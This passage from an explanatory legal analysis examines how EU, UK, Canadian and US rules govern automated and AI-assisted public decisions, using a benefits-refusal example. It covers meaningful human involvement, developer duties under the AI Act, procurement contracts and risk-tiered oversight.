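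The April draft was a text for discussion among governments and did not change the law. In October 2026, Rijo still described Article 22 with its existing three exceptions. If the April wording survives, companies such as Uber would gain more than public authorities, because authorities mostly rely on the exception for authorisation by law, which the draft leaves unchanged.

### The UK test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

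Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", as quoted in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations that place particular activities inside or outside the definition.

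The British test resembles the EU's, but failing it has different consequences. In the EU, an authority that fails the test breaks the law unless an exception applies. In the UK, an authority may usually make solely automated decisions for a task in the public interest if it gives people the safeguards in Article 22C, including human intervention on request. The old restrictions still apply to special category data. Shoosmiths point out that UK authorities therefore have less reason to involve a person before the decision. If they do and the involvement is meaningful, Article 22C no longer applies, so the applicant can lose those specific rights.

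The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on new guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the final guidance was due later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

The ICO's draft guidance proposes a broad meaning for "decision", as Wiggin's *Automated decision making* explains. But Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the scope would exclude systems that only apply rules already set by a human, such as a system that accepts or declines payment cards by type.

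That exclusion, read broadly, could cover the benefits office's income rule, since a person wrote it. The cleaner would then have no Article 22C safeguards, even though nobody had considered her case. The payment card example is much simpler than a benefit claim, so the ICO may not intend the exclusion to cover such rules. Until the final wording settles the point, an authority would be unwise to assume its fixed-rule software is exempt.

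### What an official must know before following a recommendation

Neither version of Article 22 helps much when an official really considers the case but knows nothing about the system whose advice they follow. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that English administrative law already covers this situation through the *Tameside* duty to inquire.

The duty takes its name from a dispute about schools in the 1970s. The council in Tameside had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which selected their pupils, with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils quickly while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister considered this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

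Lord Diplock, one of the judges in the House of Lords, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so he had not adequately informed himself.

Huq applies this to officials who receive recommendations from AI. If the recommendation materially influences the decision, reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

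Suppose an official in the benefits office spends 20 minutes on each file and is free to disagree with the software, which now includes a learned score. The official's involvement is probably meaningful, in which case Article 22C does not apply. But nobody in the office has asked the company how often the score is wrong for people with several jobs. On Huq's argument, the cleaner could challenge the refusal of her claim because nobody asked.

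She would still face a high threshold. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. In *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that good information matters more when the authority has wide discretion.

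Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer whom Huq cites, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks it is strict enough, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central. That seems right for an authority that never asked for any test results. It is less convincing for one that obtained a short, reassuring summary from the developer and read no further, since a court could easily find that reasonable. Huq is also arguing for how courts should extend *Tameside*, not reporting a case in which they have done so.

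### Four ways to sign 120 refusals

The following examples are invented, so the verdicts are predictions based on the guidelines and cases above. The benefits office has 120 recommended refusals to deal with each day.

A team leader who scrolls through a list of the day's recommended refusals and approves them all at once has not really taken part in the decisions under either EU or UK law. The team leader may have full authority to change every decision, but has not considered any of them. The log would show, for example, 120 approvals in the same minute and no opened files. In the EU, the office then needs a law that authorises full automation, while in the UK it must treat the refusals as automated and provide the required safeguards.

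Two clerks each handle 60 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves seven and a half minutes per case. The screen shows last month's income, the limit and the recommendation, but not the wage records. A clerk can accept the recommendation or refer the case to a supervisor. The office now records a name and a separate time for every refusal, so its records look much better in an audit.

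The office's process should still fail the test in most cases, because the clerks cannot change the outcome and see little beyond what the software has already used. But if the supervisor reads the file in a referred case and can grant the benefit, a person has taken part in that decision. The office has to apply the test to each decision, so it cannot use the careful treatment of 5 referrals to defend the other 115 decisions.

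**Review with the full file.** The reviewer sees the recommendation next to the wage records and the applicant's letter, can ask for more documents, and can override the system without anyone's permission. The reviewer also writes down the reasons for accepting or overriding the recommendation. This probably counts as taking part in the decision, and it gives the cleaner a fair chance, since someone who looks at her wages month by month will notice the February figure.

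Records matter most when a system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it, because careful and careless reviewers use the same screen. The office should be able to show which documents the reviewer opened, what the reviewer asked the applicant, and how often reviewers departed from the recommendation. The written reasons are the best evidence if they mention facts that the system did not supply. If 90% of them consist of the same pasted sentence, they support the applicant's case more than the office's. Evidence that managers reprimand reviewers for overrides would also count against the office, whatever the job description says about reviewers' authority.

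In an **independent first assessment**, the reviewer reads the application and records a provisional conclusion before seeing the software's recommendation. If the two differ, the reviewer has to explain the final choice. This is the safest of the four methods, because the recommendation cannot have influenced the provisional conclusion. It is also simple to prove, since timestamps show that the reviewer recorded the conclusion before the recommendation appeared. The office should also record any later change of mind, because a reviewer who always gives way to the software contributes little to the decision.

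At half an hour per case, 120 cases take 60 hours, a full working day for eight officials. The office could handle only some refusals this way, but the rest would then have to pass the test by other means.

Even this set-up could produce the wrong result for the cleaner. If the office's manual defines income as last month's pay, a conscientious official who follows it will refuse her, and the software's output will be the same. She will have had a human decision under Article 22, so her complaint will have to be about the rule.

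For the *Tameside* duty, the office needs a separate file about the system rather than the applicant. It should contain the test results the office received, the types of error it knew about, the questions it asked the developer and the date it last checked the answers. One file can serve all 30,000 cases if someone updates it when the software changes. The records of individual reviews depend on the software. If the "accept" button stores only a name and a date, the office will not be able to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

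## What the developer must build, document and hand over

A reviewer can open the wage records, override a recommendation or record reasons only if the developer has built the software to allow it. The EU's AI Act therefore places many of its duties on the developers of high-risk systems, meaning those used for purposes that the Act singles out for strict safeguards. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* (Mir, 2024) traces this approach to product safety law, which treats AI systems as potentially dangerous products, like lifts or toys.

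The duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Some existing systems have until August 2030 to comply.

### Who counts as the developer

The Act's definition of a developer covers public authorities as well as companies, as the law firm Osborne Clarke shows in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the benefits office writes its own software and puts it into service under its own name, it has the duties of both developer and user.

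Mir argues that an authority that commissions a tailor-made system from a contractor or a university is also its developer. The authority, rather than the contractor, then has the developer's duties. Mir welcomes this because it keeps the two sides from blurring who is responsible, but it could surprise an authority that hired a contractor because it had no technical staff. The definition also depends on whose name the system carries, so Mir's reading is less secure if the contractor supplies the system under its own brand. Many purchases probably fall in between, with the company adapting a standard product for each customer. The parties should agree which of them is the developer before they sign the contract.

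An authority can also become the developer of a system that it bought. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise the three ways in which this can happen under Article 25:

- The authority puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. Rebranding the company's product as the office's own could be enough, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
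- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. This means a change that the developer did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining a risk score on the office's own cases might qualify.
- It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by having a general office chatbot recommend which benefit claims to refuse.

It is still unclear how large a modification must be to count as substantial. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from June, the EU was still working on guidelines on this and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Changes the developer planned for do not count as substantial, so the office should ask for a list of them. The list might include moving the score's threshold or retraining the model once a year.

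A chatbot's supplier cannot always pass the duties on to its customers by being vague about the product's purpose. If its documents present the product as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the product as high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not help if the supplier's advertising shows officials using the product to decide benefit claims.

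### Which systems are high-risk

Mir notes that the Act does not cover software based solely on rules that people wrote. If the benefits office's system contained only the income rule that refused the cleaner, its developer would have none of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission's draft treats several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, but it does not make clear whether a fixed income test becomes part of that system when it is used alongside a learned score.

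Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The most important for public administration are benefits and essential services, admission to education, policing, and applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. The benefits category covers systems that evaluate eligibility and systems that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits (European Union, 2024). The list is exhaustive and does not include building permits, parking fines or ordinary tax assessments, however much money is at stake.

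A system stays on the list even if an official makes the final decision, because the European Commission looks at what the system is for. The Act differs here from Article 22 of the GDPR, whose prohibition does not apply if a human really reviews the decision. Mir approves of the Act's approach because of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page of examples, shows where the line runs for benefits:

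| What the AI system does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends to an official whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags possibly fraudulent claims, which an official then investigates | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants for social housing by urgency | High-risk |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one applicant's eligibility | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports that the official must also review | Listed use, but exempt |
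| Translates applications written in a foreign language | Listed use, but exempt |
| Suggests which official should handle an application | Not a listed use |
| Assesses companies' claims for reimbursement | Not a listed use |

Article 6(3) is meant to exempt tools that do not materially influence the outcome. The developer has to show that the system meets one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents. It may improve work a person has already finished, without changing the result. It may look for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as nobody changes a decision on that basis without proper human review. Or it may prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions. The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A tool that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt,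 but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. An automated evaluation of someone's reliability, finances or likely behaviour can influence everything an official does with the file, even if the system's formal task is small. A fraud score that only changes an applicant's place in the queue is therefore still high-risk. Sorting people by age or rating the risk of a shipment of goods is not necessarily profiling. A tool that compares an office's past eligibility decisions to check their consistency can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the officials who made them.

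Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask for the assessment, but since the 2026 amendments the public database entry no longer has to summarise the reasons.

The exemption for summaries looks too generous because it assumes that the official also reads the relevant parts of the original reports, which the developer can neither see nor enforce. An official with seven and a half minutes per case will be tempted to read only the summary. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reduces this risk, because a summarising tool loses its exemption if it is part of a larger AI system whose combined output influences the decision. The draft is not binding, and the consultation on it ran until 23 July 2026.

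### From risk assessment to registration

Work on a high-risk system begins with risk management under Article 9. The developer must identify the known and foreseeable risks of both correct use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them through design where it can, and repeat these steps for as long as the system is in use. For the benefits software, a month with back pay is a foreseeable problem, and a team leader who approves a whole list of refusals at once is a foreseeable misuse. The developer must also test the system against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

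Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where the authority will use the system. If few of the past cases involve people with two jobs, a learned score may be unreliable for the cleaner even if its overall accuracy is high. Developers may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The European Union has extended that permission to authorities using high-risk systems, so the benefits office could look for bias itself, but it does not have to.

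Under Article 12, the system must record events automatically throughout its life. The Act specifies what these logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A benefits system could therefore comply without recording which documents a reviewer opened. Developers and authorities must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but a dispute about a refusal can easily last longer.

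The developer describes all this in two sets of documents. The technical documentation under Article 11 shows regulators that the system complies, and smaller companies may use a simplified form. The instructions for use under Article 13 are for the authority. They must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail, how to interpret its output and which human oversight measures it needs. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well it performs for particular groups. These instructions would be a good start for the office's file showing that it made reasonable inquiries about the system. The office has no general right under the Act to the fuller technical documentation.

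Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, along with robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no percentage. If 95% of the recommended refusals in the benefits office are correct, 1,500 people a year are still wrongly recommended for refusal. The developer must declare the accuracy figure, and the office must decide whether it is acceptable.

Before launch, the developer carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, it does this itself, without an outside inspector. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking, so a CE marking on benefits software means that the company has declared its own product compliant. The developer also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and dealing with faults. Finally, it registers the system. Most of the register is public, but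 the entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control are not, so a visa applicant cannot look up the system that assessed the application.

### What Article 14 requires for the reviewer

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people whom the authority puts in charge must be able to do five things:

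- They can understand what the system does well and badly, and monitor it for faults. In the benefits office, they would know that the score is less reliable for people with irregular wages.
- They remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the training material would be a weak way to achieve this, and a screen that shows the evidence before the recommendation would be a stronger one.
- They can interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 is useless to reviewers who do not know whether it means an 80% probability or a place in a ranking.
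- They can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The clerks who could only accept a refusal or refer it to a supervisor lacked this power, so the office would have to give the oversight role to the supervisor.
- They can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. For benefits, a safe halt has to include some way of paying people while the system is off.

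Article 14 does not require a person to look at every case. An authority could issue decisions fully automatically and still comply if competent people monitored the system and could step in. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Data protection law and national administrative law determine whether someone has to consider the cleaner's application, while Article 14 only ensures that the software does not prevent it.

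The article also does not require proof that oversight works in practice. A developer could provide a clear screen, a working override and a good manual, and reviewers might still accept nearly every mistake the system makes.

### What a developer can know about an office

Developers can object that they do not know how each customer works. The software company might sell the same product to 40 offices. One office might give its reviewers half an hour per case, while another might give them a few minutes and reprimand them for overriding the software. The same screen could support a careful review in the first office and a token one in the second.

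Article 14(3) deals with this by letting the developer divide the work. Depending on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, the developer can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the authority to put in place, or do both. In the benefits software, the company could build in a view of the wage records, an override that requires no permission and a block on bulk approvals. It could leave training, caseloads and regular spot checks to the office.

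A developer can document whatever it can find out by testing, even if it does not know an office's staffing levels. For example, it can write that reviewers in its trials needed 15 minutes and the payslips to check a recommended refusal. The office can then work out that checking 120 refusals a day will take 30 hours, or four full-time officials, and decide whether the software still saves money. Article 9 also expects developers to consider what training users are likely to have and where they will probably use the system, so a developer cannot claim to know nothing about these conditions.

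The answer is weaker on everything that depends on management. Because the developer may use either approach, it could build in very little and instruct users to check every output carefully. A regulator could object that such an instruction does not enable anyone to do anything, but there is no settled view because the duty is not yet in force. Even a precise instruction has limited effect, since the Act leaves authorities free to organise their own staff and resources. For example, a developer can recommend 15 minutes per case but cannot make an office hire the four reviewers needed to follow that advice.

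The strength of the objection also depends on the product. It is weak for a tailor-made system, because the developer can watch the reviewers work. It is much stronger for the supplier of a general language model, who may never learn that a benefits office uses it.

### When the duties begin

The duties were to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

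Older systems get more time under Article 111. A high-risk system that was already on the market or in service before the new date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its developer and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption depends on when the first copy of that type and model lawfully went on the market or into service. The benefits office could therefore buy a copy in 2029 of a product first sold in November 2027, and neither the office nor the developer would have to meet the high-risk requirements until 2 August 2030.

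This transition gives developers a reason to leave old designs alone, because a significant improvement makes the full set of duties apply sooner. A company might hesitate to rebuild its risk score in 2028 even if the new version would treat people with irregular wages better. The office should not accept the earlier duties as a reason to keep a known fault. Many corrections will not amount to a significant change in design, and administrative law requires a lawful decision whatever the date.

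### The new penalty for withholding help

Modern systems often have several suppliers, and the party that is legally the developer may lack the information it needs. Two provisions in Article 25 are meant to address this, and breaching either can now lead to a fine.

Article 25(2) applies when someone else takes over as developer, for example because the benefits office has substantially modified the product. The original company is then no longer the developer of that system, but it must cooperate with the office. The European Union has now specified that this cooperation includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted technical access for testing. The company does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. An office that wants to repurpose an ordinary product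 should first check whether the company has specified this.

Article 25(4) requires the developer and those who supply it with models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the developer needs to comply. If the software company builds on another firm's language model, it needs such an agreement with that firm. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not, even if they are open-source.

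The 2026 amendments added both paragraphs to the Act's list of finable breaches, so a company that does not cooperate can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so an authority that is itself the developer may face no fine.

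The penalty should help most where a large supplier has had no reason to answer a small customer's questions. But a regulator has to take up the case, and Article 25 applies to the uses in Annex III only from December 2027. An authority that only uses the system gets no direct help, because Article 25(4) covers agreements between the developer and its suppliers, so the authority has to obtain its own rights by contract.

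### What the contract has to add

An authority has the most influence over a developer before it signs. For a system like the one in the benefits office, the contract should secure at least the following:

- access to the technical documentation and a test version of the system, for the office, its auditors and, if necessary, a court, with confidentiality terms to protect trade secrets
- logs that show what the reviewer saw, opened and decided, in a form that the office can read without the company's help, kept until the last deadline for a legal challenge has passed
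- test results for different kinds of cases, with the number and origin of the cases, and new results whenever the software changes
- help with complaints, including an explanation of what the system did in a particular case within a fixed number of days, and a search for other people affected by the same error
- notice of any change before it takes effect, including changes to a language model made by another firm
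- a copy of the logs and other records when the contract ends

The item on complaints is easy to forget because it costs the company money long after the sale. When the cleaner objects, the official handling her case may need to know which months the software counted. If the company charges for each question or takes two months to reply, the office will be tempted to defend the refusal without checking.

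Authorities can use model contractual clauses for buying AI, published by a community of public buyers that the European Commission supports and last updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under them, the supplier promises the buyer to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy. They also cover audits and assistance with explaining individual decisions. An authority that uses the clauses in 2027 can therefore hold the supplier of an older product to requirements that the Act may not impose on that product until 2030.

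The model clauses are voluntary and leave matters such as payment, intellectual property and liability to the parties. They also predate the 2026 amendments, so a buyer should add the newer details on cooperation between developers. The biggest risk is probably that an authority attaches the clauses and never uses them. An office gains little from a right to audit if it has no staff who can carry out an audit and no budget to hire someone.

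### Whether developers' own descriptions are enough

Before signing a contract, most authorities have to rely largely on what the seller tells them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works in the United States by studying the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about a system's purpose, data, performance and governance. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, designed the form for purchasing, and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

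The researchers collected 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive), using criteria published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled their disagreements through discussion. The team also interviewed 19 people, nine on the vendors' side and ten in public agencies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, but even there only 16 of the 39 forms received the top score. For training data, 22 forms received the lowest score. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without describing them. On performance, 21 forms contained no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Other vendors reported a figure but not which cases it was based on, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No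 vendor reported a test on publicly available data, so buyers could not compare products.

The interviews help to explain why. Many vendors treated the form as advertising, which made sense because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register. They also feared that competitors would read their answers there or obtain them through freedom of information requests. Some could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Agencies did not always press vendors for answers, and one official did not care how a product was programmed as long as it solved the problem.

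Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the forms to start a conversation, not as their only way to judge quality, and recommend adding independent audits, pilots or tests. The evidence supports this, with some limits. The sample is small and consists of vendors that had joined the coalition or wanted to sell to its members, and many of their products do not decide anything as serious as a benefit claim. The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, so a vendor with a good product scored badly if it put little effort into its answers. The researchers also worked closely with the coalition, which gave them good access but made them less independent.

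Once the Act applies, European developers will have to report accuracy in the instructions for use, and their suppliers will have to help. They can share the details with a customer without publishing them. This removes several of the reasons that the American vendors gave for saying so little. Developers will still be tempted to describe their products favourably, and the developer of a benefits system will still assess its own compliance.

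The benefits office can check some of the claims itself before it buys the system. It could choose 500 closed cases in which officials have established the right answer, including 50 with back pay, overtime or several employers. It could then ask the company to run them through the system while its staff watch. The company should not see the right answers beforehand. If the system recommends refusing most of the people with back pay, the office will have found the cleaner's problem before she applies.

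## Choosing where in the process a person must act

Software that passes a trial like this will still get some real cases wrong, so the benefits office has to decide which of its 200,000 annual applications an official will look at. An official can decide every case, only the proposed refusals, only the cases the system flags as uncertain, or only those in which the applicant asks for a person. Officials can also check a random sample. Every option except the first assumes the law lets the office issue the remaining decisions without an official.

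### Every case, or only the refusals

Having an official decide every case is legally the safest option and the only one that gives someone a chance to notice every kind of mistake, including a payment that is too low. The drawback is cost. If the office can't afford enough reviewers to read each file properly, its decisions may still legally count as automated, even though it pays for a person in every case.

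When officials review only the refusals, they check the decisions where a mistake can leave someone without money for rent. Canada's visitor visa system works this way, automating only approvals. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that an officer still screens each approved applicant for other grounds for refusing entry, and can reconsider eligibility. The immigration department does not show officers the sorting rules or the system's analysis, so neither can sway them. This is a sensible precaution, although an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility from scratch can presumably guess that the software did not approve it.

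A rule about refusals does not address delay, and a system that speeds up simple cases also determines who waits for an officer. Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration, of which about 5% clearly concerned visitor visas. One person wanted their parents to come before a baby was due in November and was afraid to risk another refusal. Others reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. It is not possible to tell from the posts whether the software caused any of this, and people with problems are probably more likely to post.

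A benefits office that reads only refusals also leaves approvals unchecked, so software alone decides how much each approved applicant receives. In recruitment the problem is reversed. Employers may be tempted to read only the best-rated applications, which would let software reject the other candidates without anyone seeing their applications. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* insists that a person must be involved for every candidate, "not just those who score highly".

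### Cases the system flags

Flagging sends officials the cases in which the system's output is uncertain, for example because a score is close to the threshold. This is efficient if the system's errors tend to be among those cases, but the cleaner's case shows why they may not be. Her February pay was far above the limit, so by the system's own measure she was one of the clearest refusals of the day. A learned model's confidence can be just as high when its input data are wrong, because it is based on patterns in past cases and cannot reflect a fact that the form has no field for.

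The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, discusses mistaken assumptions about automated decision-making systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One is that a system will hand control to a person when a case is unusual.

The office can also write its own rules for flagging applications. It could send an official any application in which last month's income was more than 1.5 times the average for the previous six months, which would have caught the back pay. Such a rule works regardless of the software's confidence level, but only for problems somebody has already thought of.

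Flags can also direct suspicion at particular groups. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. As *When is a decision automated?* explains, officers then scrutinised some applicants more than others, and the practice became public only when two organisations challenged it. Officials still made the final decisions, but two people with equally good papers could face very different checks. If closer checks turn up more reasons to refuse, the refusals will seem to confirm the risk levels.

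### Random samples and requests

Checking a random sample is the only cheap way for the office to learn how often the system is wrong in cases that nobody has questioned. Suppose officials check 2,000 of the 170,000 approvals and find mistakes in 40, or 2%. The best estimate for the whole year is then 3,400 faulty approvals, and the true figure probably lies between about 2,400 and 4,400.

The sample helps only the people in it unless the office looks for others with the same problem. It can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects 170 approvals a year would appear about twice among the 2,000, and a reviewer could easily dismiss both cases as one-offs. The office can reduce this risk by adding cases from groups it already worries about, such as people with several employers, as long as it keeps those cases out of the overall estimate.

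Review on request costs the least and focuses on people who object to a decision. It also works best with simple software, because a reviewer should find it relatively easy to correct a mistake made by a small set of written rules, as the ICO noted in an older text on AI.

Review on request misses everyone who does not ask for it, including people who have no reason to suspect a mistake. The cleaner knows that the office refused her, but someone who is awarded €180 a month instead of the €240 they are due may see only that their claim was approved. Review on request is therefore easiest to defend where people can see the mistake themselves, as when a parking fine shows somebody else's car.

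### What nine officials can check

Suppose an official has 1,500 hours a year to work on files, after leave, illness, training and meetings. The table assumes that the system flags 10% of all applications and that 5% of the people it would refuse ask for a review. Both percentages are invented.

| What officials look at | Minutes per case | Hours a year | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 applications | 25 | 83,333 | About 56 |
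| All 200,000 applications | 4 | 13,333 | About 9 |
| The 30,000 proposed refusals | 25 | 12,500 | About 8 |
| 20,000 flagged applications | 25 | 8,333 | About 6 |
| A random 2,000 approvals | 25 | 833 | About half of one |
| 1,500 requests for review | 25 | 625 | Less than half of one |

An office that bought software to save money is unlikely to hire 56 reviewers. With about nine, it can spend four minutes on every case or 25 minutes on each refusal. In four minutes, an official can compare last month's income with the limit, which the software has already done, but can hardly go through the wage records and the applicant's letter. So short a check would probably miss the cleaner's back pay, but a 25-minute review would have a fair chance of finding it.

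Reading all the refusals and a random 2,000 approvals takes 13,333 hours, the same as glancing at every decision. For the same money, the office gets a real review of its most harmful decisions and an estimate of the errors in the rest. This seems clearly better, provided a law allows the office to issue the approvals automatically.

It still leaves 168,000 approvals unread, and at an error rate of 2%, about 3,360 of them are wrong. Some recipients get money they are not entitled to, which is a loss to the public and can also hurt the recipients if the office discovers the mistake two years later and wants the money back. Others are underpaid and may never find out. A manager who looks only at overturned refusals will see neither group.

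The office could narrow this gap by treating a reduced payment as a partial refusal. If 10,000 approvals grant less than the person received the year before, spending 25 minutes reading each file would require almost three more officials. First-time applicants would still be unprotected, because they have no earlier payment to compare with the new one.

### How Canada ties the choice to a score

The office in this example is free to choose, but some governments link the choice to how much harm a decision can do. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. How to measure the risk is less obvious, but Canada uses a questionnaire.

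Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers software that supports decisions as well as software that fully automates them, including non-AI software and tools that only summarise a file for an officer. It does not cover programs that only apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. It would probably cover the cleaner's income rule, because the rule's designers had to use judgement.

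Before using a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for these measures may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level.

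The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its text of April 2023, attached these demands to the levels:

| Level | Score | Who decides the individual case | Staff training | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | No special approval |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | Documentation | No special approval |
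| III (high) | 51–75% | A person, who must also be involved at set points beforehand | Documentation and courses | The department's most senior official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person, who must also be involved at set points beforehand | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*.

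Before the amendment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that, at the lower levels, people should take part in quality assurance even where the system decides alone, be told about undesirable outputs and be able to override decisions. Departments would have to record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults. A senior official would have to approve systems at Levels I and II too. These were proposals, so a department needs to check them against the directive's current Appendix C. The consultation overview proposed no change to the rule that a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), published in November, still describes that rule as binding, although it cites the 2023 text.

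Oddly, a department can remove the requirement for a human decision by earning enough points for reducing risk. Suppose a benefits system gets 95 of the 169 risk points. That is 56%, or Level III, so an official has to make every final decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the system's score falls to about 81 points, or 48%. That puts it at Level II, where it may refuse people without an official's involvement. The same happens to any system with a risk score between about 87 and 99 points. Audit trails, consultations and privacy safeguards are useful, but they don't adequately replace an official who reads the file.

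Severity also has a limited effect on the score. Questions about the impact on people are worth up to 52 points, and questions about data up to 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and on the type of decision, and no points for anything else, would get 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. No real system would have this profile, but it shows how much the other questions dilute the weight given to the applicant's harm. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one. On questions about risk, this makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it.

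The score can depend on where people act in the process, as well as determine it. Das and colleagues report that the immigration department rated its visa system at Level II. The department judged that the system had "little to no impact" on applicants' rights and freedoms, partly because the software only approves applications. That is reasonable for applicants the software approves, but it doesn't account for the wait everyone else faces.

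### The American thresholds

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, gives US federal agencies a single threshold instead of four levels. According to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or other significant effects in certain areas, such as health and safety.

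According to National Law Review, an agency that uses high-impact AI must train its staff, provide safeguards that allow people to intervene, and offer remedies or appeals to those affected. If the AI does not meet the minimum requirements, the agency must pause it or stop using it. Agencies can waive requirements but must report the waivers publicly and justify them.

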